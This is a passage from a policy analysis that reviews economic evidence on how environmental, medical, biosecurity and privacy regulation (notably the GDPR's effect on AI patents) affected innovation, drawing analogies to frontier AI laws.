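The estimated long-run effect was negative in the ten most polluting sectors, and the gains came from the cleaner ones. The researchers had expected the largest gains in the dirtiest sectors, which had the most waste to eliminate. This result is a serious problem for Porter's explanation, because it suggests that the firms a rule affects most may be the least likely to recover its cost. As the researchers had predicted, the gains appeared in sectors exposed to foreign competition.

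These results rest on only 102 observations, and cause and effect may be hard to separate. A sector that is modernising its factories will probably buy cleaner equipment along with more productive machines, and those machines, rather than the cleaner equipment, could raise productivity two or three years later. Greenstone and colleagues, who had more data and a more convincing comparison, found the reverse pattern. Among plants at least three years old, the productivity loss grew from 1.7% to 3.1% once they included the effects of the two previous years. Dechezleprêtre and Sato cite a European study by Rubashkina and colleagues in which the loss disappeared within two years. A temporary loss therefore seems plausible for some industries, but an eventual gain is much less certain.

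Workplace safety rules are a closer parallel to AI safety rules than pollution rules are, because accidents, unlike pollution, are not a sign of wasted materials. *Regulation and Productivity in the Quebec Manufacturing Sector*, which covers 1985 to 1988, found that mandatory accident-prevention programmes and fines for breaking safety rules raised productivity growth. Protective reassignment, which moves workers away from hazardous tasks, reduced it. Perhaps the prevention programmes helped because accidents stop production. An AI laboratory could similarly gain from tests that catch faults before they force it to withdraw a model. However, a later Quebec study that combined five kinds of safety enforcement into one measure over a longer period found no clear effect.

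### Two paths from a rule to profit

Productivity studies show the end result of regulation but not whether innovation contributed to it. In *Environmental Policy, Innovation and Performance*, Lanoie, Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues (2007) tried to trace every step from regulation through innovation to business performance. They used a 2003 survey that asked managers of 4,144 factories in seven countries how strict their environmental rules were, whether they had a budget for environmental research, and how well the business was doing.

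Factories under very strict rules were more likely to have such a research budget, as the weak version predicts. The research was associated with better business performance. Multiplying the two effects gives an indirect gain of about 0.05 on the study's statistical scale. But strict rules also had a direct effect of about −0.14, probably because much of the compliance spending added to production costs. Innovation therefore recovered a little over a third of the direct loss.

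A hypothetical factory earns $100 million a year until a strict rule requires filters and extra staff that cost $14 million a year. The rule also leads the factory to research its production process, and that research saves $5 million a year after its own cost.

| | Yearly profit |
|---|---|
| No rule | $100 million |
| Rule, without the research | $86 million |
| Rule, with the research | $91 million |

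Comparing the last two rows makes the research look like a great success, but a comparison with the first row shows that the rule cost the factory $9 million. The savings would have to be nearly three times as large for the strong version to be true of this factory. Similarly, if a laboratory reports that a safety rule led it to a useful discovery, that benefit still has to be weighed against the cost of the rule.

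The survey's evidence on the path through innovation is fragile. The final step used only 1,656 factories, and the benefit of research for business performance was significant only at the 10% level. It was not significant when the researchers used total research spending instead of the environmental budget. The direct loss may also partly reflect perception, because managers of struggling factories may be more inclined to call the rules strict. The researchers reported "qualified support" for the strong version in their 2007 draft but none in the journal article (Lanoie, Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues, 2011).

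### Leaders and laggards

Highly productive firms may do better under strict rules than less productive firms do. Dechezleprêtre and Sato describe a study by Albrizio, Kozluk and Zipperer of 60,000 companies in 23 countries over 21 years. After environmental policy tightened, productivity growth rose temporarily, which left productivity permanently higher. The gains went mainly to the most productive industries and firms, while less productive firms lost. Dechezleprêtre and Sato suggest that more productive firms are better able to profit from the changes a rule requires. Less productive firms are also less able to survive mistakes. In Greenstone and colleagues' data, 9.2% of the least productive tenth of plants closed each year, almost three times the rate among the others.

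This may not carry over to frontier AI, even though its laboratories are among the most technologically advanced companies in the world. Environmental policy usually binds leaders and laggards alike, so a leader can gain customers from competitors that cope badly. The American frontier laws apply mainly to the leaders, because small developers fall below their thresholds, so a leading laboratory would pay for compliance while some of its weaker competitors paid nothing.

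The finding probably applies better to differences among the regulated laboratories. If a set of tests costs $50 million a year, that is 0.25% of revenue for a laboratory that earns $20 billion and 10% for one that earns $500 million. The largest laboratory may also already have the staff and tools for the tests. It could then extend its lead without becoming more productive, and if weaker competitors put less pressure on it, the frontier might advance more slowly.

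A frontier laboratory may have to invent a safeguard itself to comply with a safety rule, whereas a leading manufacturer can often meet a pollution rule by buying equipment that someone else has developed.

### How much polluting industry has moved

Firms can also respond to a rule by producing somewhere else. The pollution haven hypothesis is that strict rules push dirty industry towards countries with lax ones. Dechezleprêtre and Sato reviewed the evidence and found that the effect exists but is usually small. The table gives some of the estimates they report.

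| What researchers compared | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| American industries whose pollution-control costs rose by 1%, 1977–1986 | Net imports up 0.4% from Mexico and 0.6% from Canada |
| Pairs of countries whose energy prices differed by 10% more, 1996–2011 | Imports up 0.2% |
| US states whose relative pollution-control costs rose by 10%, 1977–1994 | Foreign investment in manufacturing down 0.8%, and in chemicals down 2% |
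| American multinationals in counties that failed air-quality limits | Foreign assets up 5.3% and foreign output up 9% |
| Counties in New York State that failed air-quality limits, 1980–1990 | Nearly 63% fewer plants moving in |

Environmental regulation has the largest effect on where firms locate when they are choosing between nearby places. A factory owner choosing between two counties in New York State has similar workers, customers and transport in both, so a difference in regulation can decide the choice. Moving to another country changes all three, and together they usually matter more than the cost of controlling pollution. Researchers have found little evidence that the European carbon market increased imports of cement and steel.

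Local losses can greatly exaggerate national ones. Greenstone estimated in 2002 that strict air rules led the affected American counties to lose about 590,000 jobs over 15 years, or 3.4% of manufacturing employment. Some of the lost activity had moved to counties with laxer rules.

The international effects may be small partly because complying was cheap. In 2005 the average American manufacturing plant spent 0.4% of its revenue on meeting environmental rules, and even steelworks, paper mills and oil refineries spent only about 1%. An AI rule that cost a laboratory 10% of its budget would be far outside the range of this evidence. Governments may also have exempted the exporters most likely to leave, which would make relocation look less responsive to regulation than it is.

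Averages also hide differences in mobility. Ederington, Levinson and Minier found the effect of environmental rules hard to detect in industries with a lot of fixed capital, and warned that an average across all industries understates it for those that can move easily. A steelworks cannot leave without abandoning its furnaces. An AI laboratory's researchers could move more easily than a steelworks, but its data centres could not.

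## Safety rules and liability in medicine and biology

Medicine and biology are closer comparisons for frontier AI regulation than pollution is. Pollution is a by-product of making something else, whereas laws on frontier AI deal with a product that may itself be dangerous, and with research that may be dangerous before there is any product to sell. In medicine and biology, regulators decide which devices and drugs firms may sell, courts make firms pay for injuries, and governments restrict some kinds of research directly.

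### A radiation scare and safer scanners

In October 2009, news broke that the Cedars-Sinai hospital in Los Angeles had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during CT scans of the brain, which combine many X-rays into a detailed picture. The hospital had changed a scanner's settings to show blood flow more clearly. The New York Times ran more than 20 articles on medical radiation over the next two years. The share of patients who believed that a CT scan could raise their lifetime risk of cancer rose from 3% in a 2002 survey to 25% in a 2010 survey.

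No new law followed, although members of Congress proposed compulsory certification for the staff who operate scanners. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, concluded that the manufacturers had broken no rules, but it suggested improvements and took longer to approve new radiation devices. The scare is therefore mainly evidence of how firms respond when customers become more afraid of a product, and they may respond differently to a rule.

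Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, compared patents on radiation safety, such as shielding and exposure control, with patents on other features of the same kinds of machine. They estimated that, from 2010 on, the average safety category received 1.78 more patent applications a year than the 1.63 it would otherwise have received, an increase of about 110%.

Patenting on the other features, such as image quality, stayed level, so firms do not seem to have simply moved engineers from those features to safety. When Galasso and Luo used more distant technologies for comparison, such as ultrasound and artificial joints, they still found an increase in safety patents, usually of 56% to 87%. The increase was 36% in their strictest test, which excluded every firm that also patented in the comparison group.

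Applications to the FDA for new diagnostic devices that use radiation also rose, by about 30% relative to other devices, though this estimate falls just short of statistical significance. The increase came from products whose applications mentioned the radiation dose. The number of other radiation devices barely changed, so there is no sign that safety work crowded out other product development.

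Before the scare, buyers had mostly wanted speed and sharp images. After it, manufacturers began with easy improvements, such as displaying the dose and warning when it was too high. They also returned to a 1970s method of building the image, in which a computer starts with a guess and corrects it repeatedly. The industry had shelved this method because it took about 45 minutes to produce one slice, compared with 30 seconds for the standard method. It was still slower on modern computers, and radiologists needed time to get used to how the images looked, but it could cut the radiation dose by up to 90%.

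The scare led doctors to order fewer scans. Among patients on Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, high-radiation procedures fell by about 20% relative to those with little or no radiation. The scare also increased the market for safer scanners, as hospitals became about 25% more likely to replace or upgrade a CT scanner than an ordinary chest X-ray machine.

This may not always happen. In Galasso and Luo's model, greater fear makes safer products more profitable and riskier ones less so. Total innovation probably rises if existing products are much less safe than science allows, and falls if they are already about as safe as possible. CT scanner makers had an unused method that could remove most of the radiation dose. AI laboratories can probably still make cheap improvements to testing and monitoring, but nobody knows whether an equivalent method exists for making a highly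 capable model reliably safe.

The five largest manufacturers increased their safety patents by about 280%, and smaller ones by about 110%. The scare seems to have strengthened the leaders, who could afford the harder redesign and had the most customers to sell it to.

### Suppliers who stopped selling

In the implant industry, the threat of lawsuits reduced innovation. Vitek, the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints, went bankrupt in 1990 after its implants began to fail. Since Vitek could not pay, patients sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied a polymer for the joints. Each joint contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and the company had earned only a few thousand dollars in total from selling it. DuPont faced 651 lawsuits and won every case that went to trial, but its defense took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

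DuPont stopped selling materials for any permanent implant, and other large suppliers left the market too. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers and gave fear of lawsuits as their main reason.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured how liability risk affected implants such as heart valves and replacement hips. They left out jaw and breast implants, which had caused the scandals, and compared patents on the remaining implants with patents on other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. Implant patenting fell to 36% below the expected level. The patents that later inventors cited most also declined, so the loss was not limited to trivial inventions. Applications to the FDA to sell the riskiest class of implants fell by about half, although that estimate is less precise.

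Foreign firms that sold implants in the United States hardly changed their patenting, although they were also exposed to lawsuits and to any fear of implants among patients. This suggests that neither problem caused the decline in implant patenting. Foreign firms could buy materials from suppliers outside the United States, whom American patients were less likely to sue. At most 17% of the decline came from firms switching from implants to other devices. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers of raw materials from liability unless they had helped to design or make the implant, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

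Patenting on the polymers did not fall, even at DuPont, because implants were such a small part of the suppliers' business that losing them made no difference to their research. The lawsuits harmed innovation among the customers of the company being sued, so someone who studied only that company would have concluded that they did no harm.

Galasso and Luo put the cost of the lost devices at no less than $4.1 billion a year. They did not subtract the injuries that some of those devices would have caused, so the net loss to society may be smaller.

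A scanner manufacturer could respond to its customers' fears by making a better scanner. DuPont did not design the joints and could not tell which of its many customers made safe ones, so the cheapest way to protect itself was to leave the market. A frontier laboratory designs its own models, so it is better placed to make them safer, but a company that rents computers to thousands of small AI firms would be closer to DuPont's position if it were liable for all those firms.

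### Lawsuits against the manufacturers

When patients sue the firm that designed a medical device, research continues but new products arrive late. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020. Sixteen of them faced mass litigation, in which a court handles hundreds or thousands of similar claims together, totaling more than 215,000 cases. They compared each firm's new products in a category during the lawsuits with those it released in that category before and afterwards, and with new products in categories without lawsuits.

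In years without litigation, a firm had about a 37% chance of applying to sell at least one new product in an affected category. During the lawsuits, which lasted about seven years on average, that chance fell by about 40%, to roughly 22%. Competitors in the same category that had not been sued slowed down about half as much. Firms did not launch fewer products in other categories, even closely related ones. In the affected categories, launches returned to normal around the second year after the litigation ended.

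Patenting did not fall during the lawsuits, and may have risen. A larger share of the patents concerned safety, but that share returned to its earlier level after the litigation ended. Devices that firms launched during or after the lawsuits also led to fewer reports of death and injury. This evidence is weaker because nobody knows how many patients used each device, and devices with fewer users normally produce fewer reports.

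One reason for the delay is that a patient's lawyer may present a new design as proof that the old one was defective. Launches stayed low until the litigation ended, however long it took, which suggests that firms were waiting for the courts rather than for product development. The law can therefore encourage a firm to invent a safer product but also to wait before selling it. This delays release rather than slowing research, but seven years would be an extremely long delay in AI.

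Lawsuits are not random, and a firm with a troubled product might have launched fewer products even without being sued. To address this, Galasso and Luo used an unusual FDA policy. From 1999 to 2019, the agency let some manufacturers report injuries and malfunctions to a database that the public could not see, which eventually held 5.8 million reports. Lawyers look for potential cases in the FDA's public records, so two products with similar safety problems could face different risks of a lawsuit. When Galasso and Luo used only these differences in risk, they estimated an even larger fall in launches.

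These results concern firms that were already in court, but the possibility of a lawsuit also affects firms that nobody has sued. The evidence on those firms is more favourable to liability. Brookings' *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies*, also by Galasso and Luo, describes two studies. Viscusi and Moore found in 1993 that large American manufacturers with higher liability insurance costs generally did more research, unless those costs were exceptionally high. Limiting doctors' liability for mistakes gives them less reason to buy equipment that prevents mistakes, and Galasso and Luo's 2017 study found that device patenting fell significantly in states that did this.

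Liability therefore seems to encourage safety research when it falls on someone who can make the product safer and still earn money from it. Brookings adds that liability is more likely to suppress innovation when damages are enormous, when safer designs are impossible or too expensive, or when court decisions are unpredictable. A catastrophe caused by AI could involve both enormous damages and unpredictable court decisions.

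### Approval before sale

Courts act after an injury, whereas the FDA examines many products before anyone can buy them. A firm must provide scientific evidence that the riskiest devices, such as pacemakers, are safe and effective. For a moderate-risk device, it usually only has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one that is already legal.

In 1962 Congress amended the drug laws to require firms to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that this added requirement deterred innovation. His article is the classic economic case against requiring approval before sale. But a fall in the number of new drugs can greatly exaggerate the loss to patients. Suppose firms launch 50 drugs a year and 20 of them do not work. A new requirement keeps out all 20, along with five good drugs whose makers cannot afford the trials. The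 number of new drugs falls by half, but the number that work falls by only a sixth, from 30 to 25.

It is also hard to know how many drugs firms would have launched without the amendments. The law applied to the whole country at once, so there were no unregulated American firms for comparison. Drug research could have slowed for other reasons, such as a shortage of easy discoveries.

Research on medical devices gives some support to both sides. Galasso and Luo cite a 2023 study by Rogers in which deregulation was associated with more new medical technologies, and a 2017 study by Stern of how uncertainty about approval can put the first firm in a new field at a disadvantage. That firm may have to pay to find out what evidence the regulator will accept, while later firms can follow its example. If governments licensed frontier models, the laboratory with the newest capability would probably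 face the same problem.

Grennan and Town found in 2020 that strict quality requirements made doctors more willing to use coronary stents, the small tubes that hold open a heart patient's arteries, by easing their worries about quality. Approval requirements can thus make research more expensive while increasing the market for the resulting product.

Approval can also protect a firm from lawsuits. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that patients could not use state liability law to challenge the features of a device that the FDA had already examined in its strictest review. Litigation over such devices then fell relative to litigation over risky devices that had gone through the lighter process, and the remaining lawsuits were no longer associated with fewer product launches. Estimates of what approval costs a firm should therefore subtract what the firm saves on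 litigation.

### Limits on stem cell research

Some rules apply to research long before a product exists. In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for work on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Scientists obtain these cells from human embryos, so the objection was ethical rather than about accidents. Federal money could pay for research on stem cell lines that already existed, but not for creating new lines or studying them. Private donors and state governments could still fund any of this work.

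Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, identified the most important early papers in the field and counted the later papers that cited them. They did the same for RNA interference, a breakthrough of the same period that the policy did not affect, and compared the United States with other countries. American output was 35% to 40% below what they expected. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and the United States recovered between 2004 and 2007.

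Scientists at elite American universities recovered almost completely because they found other sources of money. Harvard, for instance, soon began raising money from private donors. Scientists who worked with partners in less restrictive countries also suffered less. State money came more slowly, and the first state to award grants, New Jersey, did not do so until December 2005. A laboratory that used both federal money and forbidden cell lines had to keep the two kinds of work physically separate, which rich universities could more easily afford.

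The estimate does not measure how much research the world lost, because a comparison between countries counts a project twice if it moves from an American team to a foreign one. The count also misses work that took a new direction and did not build on the early papers.

The policy gave scientists their first clear route to federal money for this research, so the shortfall was not a drop from an earlier level of federal support. Many scientists disliked the terms, however. Most of the permitted cell lines were contaminated with mouse cells and had little value for treating patients.

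Frontier AI laboratories have plenty of private money, like the universities whose stem cell research recovered fastest, so a condition on public grants would hardly slow them. But a law that also restricted privately funded research would prevent laboratories from relying on private money as those universities did, so the quick recovery in stem cell research is a poor guide to how they would cope with such a law.

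### Security rules for dangerous pathogens

After someone sent anthrax spores through the US mail in 2001, Congress tightened the rules on "select agents", the microbes and toxins that could most easily become weapons. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 and the Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002 restricted who could work with these agents and required far more security and record-keeping. The government also increased funding for research on them, as Scientific American's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* explains.

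In 2010, Dias, Casman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied the effects of laws restricting research on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. They counted papers on both before and after the laws, using papers on another bacterium, *Klebsiella*, for comparison. According to CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010), the restrictions did not stifle the research but did make it more costly. The number of papers rose, new scientists entered the field, and more organisations worked together. Discover's *Study* gives the number of papers per million dollars of funding, which can be used to calculate the cost per paper.

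| Subject | Papers per $1 million before the laws | Papers per $1 million after | Cost per paper before | Cost per paper after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 |

For *Klebsiella*, the number of papers per million dollars did not change. Scientists told Casman's team about heavy administrative duties, so the rules probably explain part of the rise in cost per paper. But the increase in funding may also explain much of it. Suppose a field's funding rises from $10 million to $100 million, and its output rises from 170 papers to 300. The number of papers per million dollars falls from 17 to three, as it did for anthrax, even if no rule has changed. A small field cannot use ten times as much money equally well, because it has to train people and build secure laboratories before it can publish more. The comparison with *Klebsiella*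 helps to rule out a general rise in the cost of microbiology, but it cannot rule out the effect of a sudden increase in funding, because *Klebsiella* research presumably had no such increase.

The laws also restricted international collaboration, according to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism*. In stem cell research, foreign partners gave American scientists a way around the policy because it restricted only funding, but a rule on who may handle a dangerous material can prevent such partnerships.

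Security rules can also obstruct research that would make people safer. *Pathogen Security* describes a warning from the scientists Casadevall and Relman that the American rules might hinder work on countermeasures and so make society more vulnerable to biological attack. Researchers developing a treatment for anthrax usually need access to anthrax. Similarly, researchers studying how a dangerous AI model deceives its users need access to that model, so strict limits on access could slow safety research as well as other AI work.

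Safety rules can also have gaps in coverage. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a key limitation of the select agent programme is that it covers only whole genomes and so misses dangerous shorter sequences. A computing threshold for AI models has a similar weakness if developers can reach the same capability with less computing power.

### Which cases come closest to AI

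The pathogen rules are the closest match for the dangers of frontier AI, because a single mistake or theft could harm huge numbers of people who never chose to take the risk. The scanner industry is a better match for how frontier laboratories make decisions, because a few large private firms compete to sell a complicated product they can redesign. None of the cases matches frontier AI in both ways, and none involves a product that helps invent its own successor.

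| Case | Type of rule | Effect on total innovation | Effect on safety innovation | Closeness to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT scanners after 2009 | No new law; public alarm, then voluntary standards | New products up about 30% | Safety patents up about 110%, or 36% to 87% with other comparison groups | Medium: similar market, but buyers had their own reasons to pay for safety |
| Medical implants after 1990 | Liability that reached suppliers | Implant patents down 36% | Not measured | Low for laboratories, higher for their suppliers |
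| Device lawsuits, 1995–2020 | Liability of manufacturers | Launches down about 40% in affected categories until the lawsuits ended; no fall in patents | Safety patents up during the lawsuits | Medium: the firm can redesign its product, but injuries are limited and easier to trace |
| US drug amendments of 1962 | Approval before sale | Down, according to Peltzman | Unclear, because a count of new drugs does not measure it | Medium: similar to a licence for models, but drugs change more slowly |
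| Stem cells after 2001 | Conditions on public funding | US output 35% to 40% below expectations, then a recovery | None intended | Low: an ethical rule that left private money free |
| Dangerous pathogens after 2001 | Limits on access, plus security and record-keeping | More papers, at roughly two to six times the cost each | Not measured; some scientists feared a loss of work on countermeasures | High for the danger, lower for the economics, because public money paid for the growth |

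## European privacy law and AI patents

The laws on frontier AI are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on research. The closest evidence comes from the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. It affects anyone who trains AI on personal data, and several teams of economists have compared AI patents from before and after it took effect.

### What the law restricts

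*Innovation and the GDPR*, Martin and von Grafenstein's critical review of the economic evidence, explains that an organisation needs a legal basis, such as consent, to process personal data. It must state its purpose in advance and keep to it, hold no more personal data than it needs, assess serious risks, and document all of this. People can ask to see, correct or delete the data a firm holds about them. The law also applies to foreign firms that serve Europeans. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

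The GDPR bans almost no use of data outright, but a hospital that holds scans to treat its patients, for example, needs legal grounds before it can use them to train a diagnostic model. The law also limits some fully automated decisions, and Stanford HAI's *Regulating AI Through Data Privacy* notes that many uses of AI fall into this category.

European privacy law mainly affects AI researchers by making personal data scarcer and more expensive. The theory of directed technical change predicts that they will turn to methods that need less of it.

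### A small shift towards methods that need less data

In *Data-Biased Innovation*, Frey, Presidente and Andres tested this prediction on patent applications from 57 countries and 76 industries between 2010 and 2021. They sorted AI patents by how much data their methods need. Deep learning, which trains a large neural network on a great many examples, counts as data-intensive. The data-saving group includes hand-written rules, Bayesian statistics, synthetic (computer-generated) data and transfer learning, which reuses what a model learned on one task for another. Inventors were moving towards data-intensive methods throughout the 2010s, so the law was pushing against a strong trend.

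Firms based in the EU accounted for most of the shift towards data-saving methods after the GDPR. Martin and von Grafenstein report that the regulation increased these firms' data-saving patents by 1.6%, reduced their data-intensive patents by 1.5%, and reduced their AI patents overall by 1.1%.

The rise and the fall are almost equal in percentage terms, but they probably involved very different numbers of patents. If every AI patent belongs to one group or the other, the three percentages imply that without the law, EU firms would have filed about 870 data-intensive patents for every 130 data-saving ones. For every 1,000 patents they would have filed, they lost 13 data-intensive ones and gained two data-saving ones. If so, the law did redirect research, but only about one in six of the lost patents was replaced by a patent on a method that needs less data.

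The shift did not give Europe a specialty either. American companies kept a wide lead even in data-saving patents. Within Europe, established companies strengthened their position, as they had been doing before the law.

### A larger loss, dated from 2011

Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau (2025), in *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world*, found a loss about ten times as large. They counted about 560,000 AI patents from the US patent office, covering 48 countries from 2000 to 2019, and used difference-in-differences to compare EU members with countries that have weaker privacy laws. From 2011 on, the EU countries produced 10.8% fewer AI patents a year than expected from the trend in the other countries.

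Yoon and colleagues measure the law's effect from 2011, although it did not apply until 2018. They argue that inventors began to adapt as soon as the European Data Protection Supervisor, an EU watchdog, set out a comprehensive approach in 2011 that revived a long-stalled reform. They report that the effect also appears if they measure from 2016, when the EU adopted the law, or from 2018.

The early date makes it harder to attribute the gap to privacy law, however. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet made a breakthrough in image recognition and set off the deep learning boom, which American and Chinese companies came to dominate. European companies may have been slower to join because they had less capital or because few were large technology firms. In that case, a gap would have opened at about the same time without any privacy law. The two groups of countries had followed similar paths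 from 2003 to 2010, as the method requires, but this does not rule out a shock just afterwards. Yoon and colleagues partly address the problem by accounting for each country's research spending and earlier AI patents, and by repeating the analysis without the countries that patent most.

The article's percentages also need correcting. The model estimates effects on a logarithmic scale, where −0.108 means a fall of 10.2%, not 10.8%. The error is small here but grows with the size of the effect. The article reports that some countries filed 103% fewer patents, which is impossible; the correct figure is 64%.

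That extreme figure comes from the article's analysis of national culture, its main subject. The estimated effect ranges from a severe loss to a clear gain, depending on a country's scores for traits such as how readily people accept hierarchy. Yoon and colleagues conclude that culture shapes how inventors respond to the law. But all these countries have the same law, so such large differences might also mean that the estimates reflect something else, such as each country's mix of industries.

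### No absolute decline after three European packages

Tomić and Dragičević reach the opposite conclusion in a July 2026 discussion paper from the London School of Economics. They looked at the GDPR, the European Green Deal (a climate programme announced in 2019) and the AI Act. For each, they counted European Patent Office applications in the relevant technology, and found that none of the three led to an absolute fall in applications in the EU.

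| Package | Patents counted | Years compared | EU growth | US growth | Growth elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Computer security and cryptography | 2015–17 and 2019–22 | 22.6% | 47.4% | 40.4% |
| Green Deal | Climate technology | 2016–18 and 2019–21 | 20.2% | 3.2% | 24.7% |
| AI Act | Core AI methods | 2016–20 and 2021 | 97.9% | 78.6% | 102.3% |

These fields were growing so fast that a law could have greatly reduced Europe's growth without causing an absolute fall. The EU did better than the United States in two of the three rows but trailed the rest of the world in all three.

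The GDPR row counts inventions for securing computers and encrypting messages rather than AI inventions, so it cannot contradict the two studies of AI patents. A privacy law should encourage security and encryption inventions, so their slow growth in Europe is, if anything, evidence against the weak Porter hypothesis.

Tomić and Dragičević answer that the European shortfall disappears among high-quality patents, which grew by 70.9% in the EU and 44.2% in the United States. But they count a patent as high-quality if its applicants come from several countries or its inventors from at least three. This measures international collaboration more than quality, since a team spread across France, Belgium and Germany qualifies but one spread across California, Texas and New York does not.

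The AI Act row is the weakest. Tomić and Dragičević date the Act from the Commission's proposal in April 2021, three years before the EU adopted it, and their data end that year, so 2021 is the only year they can compare with earlier ones. Most inventions patented in 2021 must have come from research that began before the proposal. Firms did not yet have to comply with the Act, so the comparison cannot show what compliance costs. The EU was also spending heavily on chips and digital research, and this spending grew so closely in step with its rules that Tomić and Dragičević could not separate their effects. They present the result as the combined effect of both.

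### A test that could not find harm

The same paper uses synthetic control, which estimates how an unregulated EU would have developed from a weighted mix of other countries, chosen to track the EU before the rule. Any gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect. For privacy technology, the best mix was 70% United States and 30% Japan, and the EU ended up 4.6 percentage points below it. For AI, the EU ended up 3.8 points above its comparison mix. For climate technology, no mix fitted well enough to be useful.

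To find out whether chance could explain these gaps, Tomić and Dragičević repeated the analysis for each of the 11 comparison countries, as if that country had introduced the rule. The GDPR shortfall ranked third out of 12, which gives a p-value of 3/12, or 0.25. The p-values for the Green Deal and the AI Act were 0.75 and 0.58, so all three are well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

But with only 12 places in the ranking, the smallest possible p-value is 1/12, or about 0.083. No loss caused by a law, however large, could have been statistically significant in this test, so the lack of a significant result is not evidence that Europe had no loss.

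### What explains the research gap with the United States

American research spending is a larger share of GDP than Europe's, and the gap grew from 0.82 percentage points in 2005 to 1.40 in 2023. The gap did not widen faster after any of the three packages. Tomić and Dragičević used data on 33 countries to estimate how much of the gap various factors explain.

| Factor | Share of the gap explained |
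|---|---|
| Fragmented capital markets | 51% |
| Mix of industries | 48% |
| Public research spending | 34% |
| Availability of venture capital | 12% |
| Size and integration of the market | 8% |
| Strictness of regulation | 1.7% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because the factors overlap. The figure for regulation could plausibly be anywhere from −4.0% to 9.7%.

This is reasonable evidence against the idea that general red tape explains most of Europe's deficit. It is poor evidence about privacy or AI law, because it measures strictness with an Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) index of product-market regulation, which covers such things as state ownership and barriers to new firms. A country could pass a very strict AI law without changing its score much. Regulation may also have partly caused some of the other factors. If the GDPR drove away venture capital,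 the calculation would attribute the lost research to a shortage of venture capital rather than to the GDPR.

The paper also does not rule out relocation. Each year between 2018 and 2022, European applicants filed 22 to 47 more AI patents with US-based inventors than American applicants filed with EU-based ones. Tomić and Dragičević take this as evidence against a brain drain. But patent records list an inventor's current residence, so a researcher who left Paris for San Francisco to join an American company would appear as a US-based inventor at an American company and would not be included in either count.

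### Why the patent studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies define a loss, and both findings can be true. Tomić and Dragičević stress that European patenting never fell, while Yoon and colleagues measure how far it fell short of what they would have expected without the law.

The results may also depend on which countries are compared with Europe. Yoon and colleagues left out Argentina, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Switzerland because their privacy laws are about as strict as Europe's. Rydfors's student thesis, *The Impact of the GDPR on AI Innovation*, compared Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands with Canada and Israel, and found no significant change in AI patenting and no shift towards data-saving methods. With only five countries, it could easily miss a change of 1% or 2%. Including Israel may also have hidden part of the effect, because comparing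 countries with similarly strict laws cancels out the effect of those laws. But excluding Japan and South Korea, as Yoon and colleagues did, leaves few other rich countries with strong technology industries to compare with Europe.

American companies must also follow the GDPR when they serve Europeans, so no comparison group is completely free of the law. If the law slowed American companies too, the gap between Europe and America understates the damage.

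Timing can bias the results in the same direction. If firms began adapting to the law in 2011 or 2012, a study that uses 2015 to 2017 as its "before" period has a baseline that the law had already affected.

A loss of about 1% is more credible than one of about 10%, because *Data-Biased Innovation* compares applicants by how exposed they were to the law as well as by where they were based. But EU firms account for most of the shift it found, so the deep learning boom could have affected that estimate too.

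### Fewer new products, more improvements to old ones

Patents come early in the life of a product. *The impact of the EU General data protection regulation on product innovation* (Blind, Niebel and Rammer, 2023) looked at what firms eventually sold, using a yearly survey of German firms from 2011 to 2020, with 6,190 firms in the main analysis. In one survey, managers said whether data protection rules had affected their innovation. Between 2018 and 2020, firms that reported a negative effect made up about 32% of the sample, and firms that reported a positive one made up about 4%.

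Among the affected firms, the share of sales from products new to the market fell by 0.9 percentage points, a large drop given that it would otherwise have been about 2.9%. The share from products new only to the firm rose by 1.8 points, and total sales from innovation did not change significantly. Blind and colleagues think the law forced firms to reorganise their data, which helped them improve existing products but left fewer resources for new ones.

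Martin and von Grafenstein suggest a less flattering explanation: some of the product changes that firms had to make to comply with the law were large enough to count as innovations in the survey, even if customers would not pay extra for them. This would explain why sales from incremental innovation rose even at firms that called the law an obstacle. The survey cannot show which explanation is right. It also relied on managers to report whether the law had affected their firms, and some may have blamed it for failures with other causes.

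Frey and Presidente, in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, studied companies outside the EU that sell to European consumers. Among technology firms, greater exposure was associated with a 2.1% fall in profits but no fall in sales, so compliance costs probably explain the drop. Smaller companies suffered most, and the effect on profits faded after about a year. Patenting in fields related to the GDPR sped up, as the weak Porter hypothesis predicts, while the fall in profits counts against the strong version, at least in the short run. Frey and Presidente do not insist that the law caused either change.

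The GDPR also created a market for software that tracks consent and controls access to data, which is the kind of innovation the law was intended to prompt. The industry produced several start-ups worth more than $1 billion, but American firms came to dominate it, and most of the innovation happened in the United States.

In a study of 11 large American financial companies, those with more European business later invested more in machine learning, perhaps because European privacy law had made them organize their data. Martin and von Grafenstein find this argument intriguing but doubt that it applies to ordinary European firms, which are poorer and cannot use looser American rules for the rest of their business.

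### Investors, apps and drug trials

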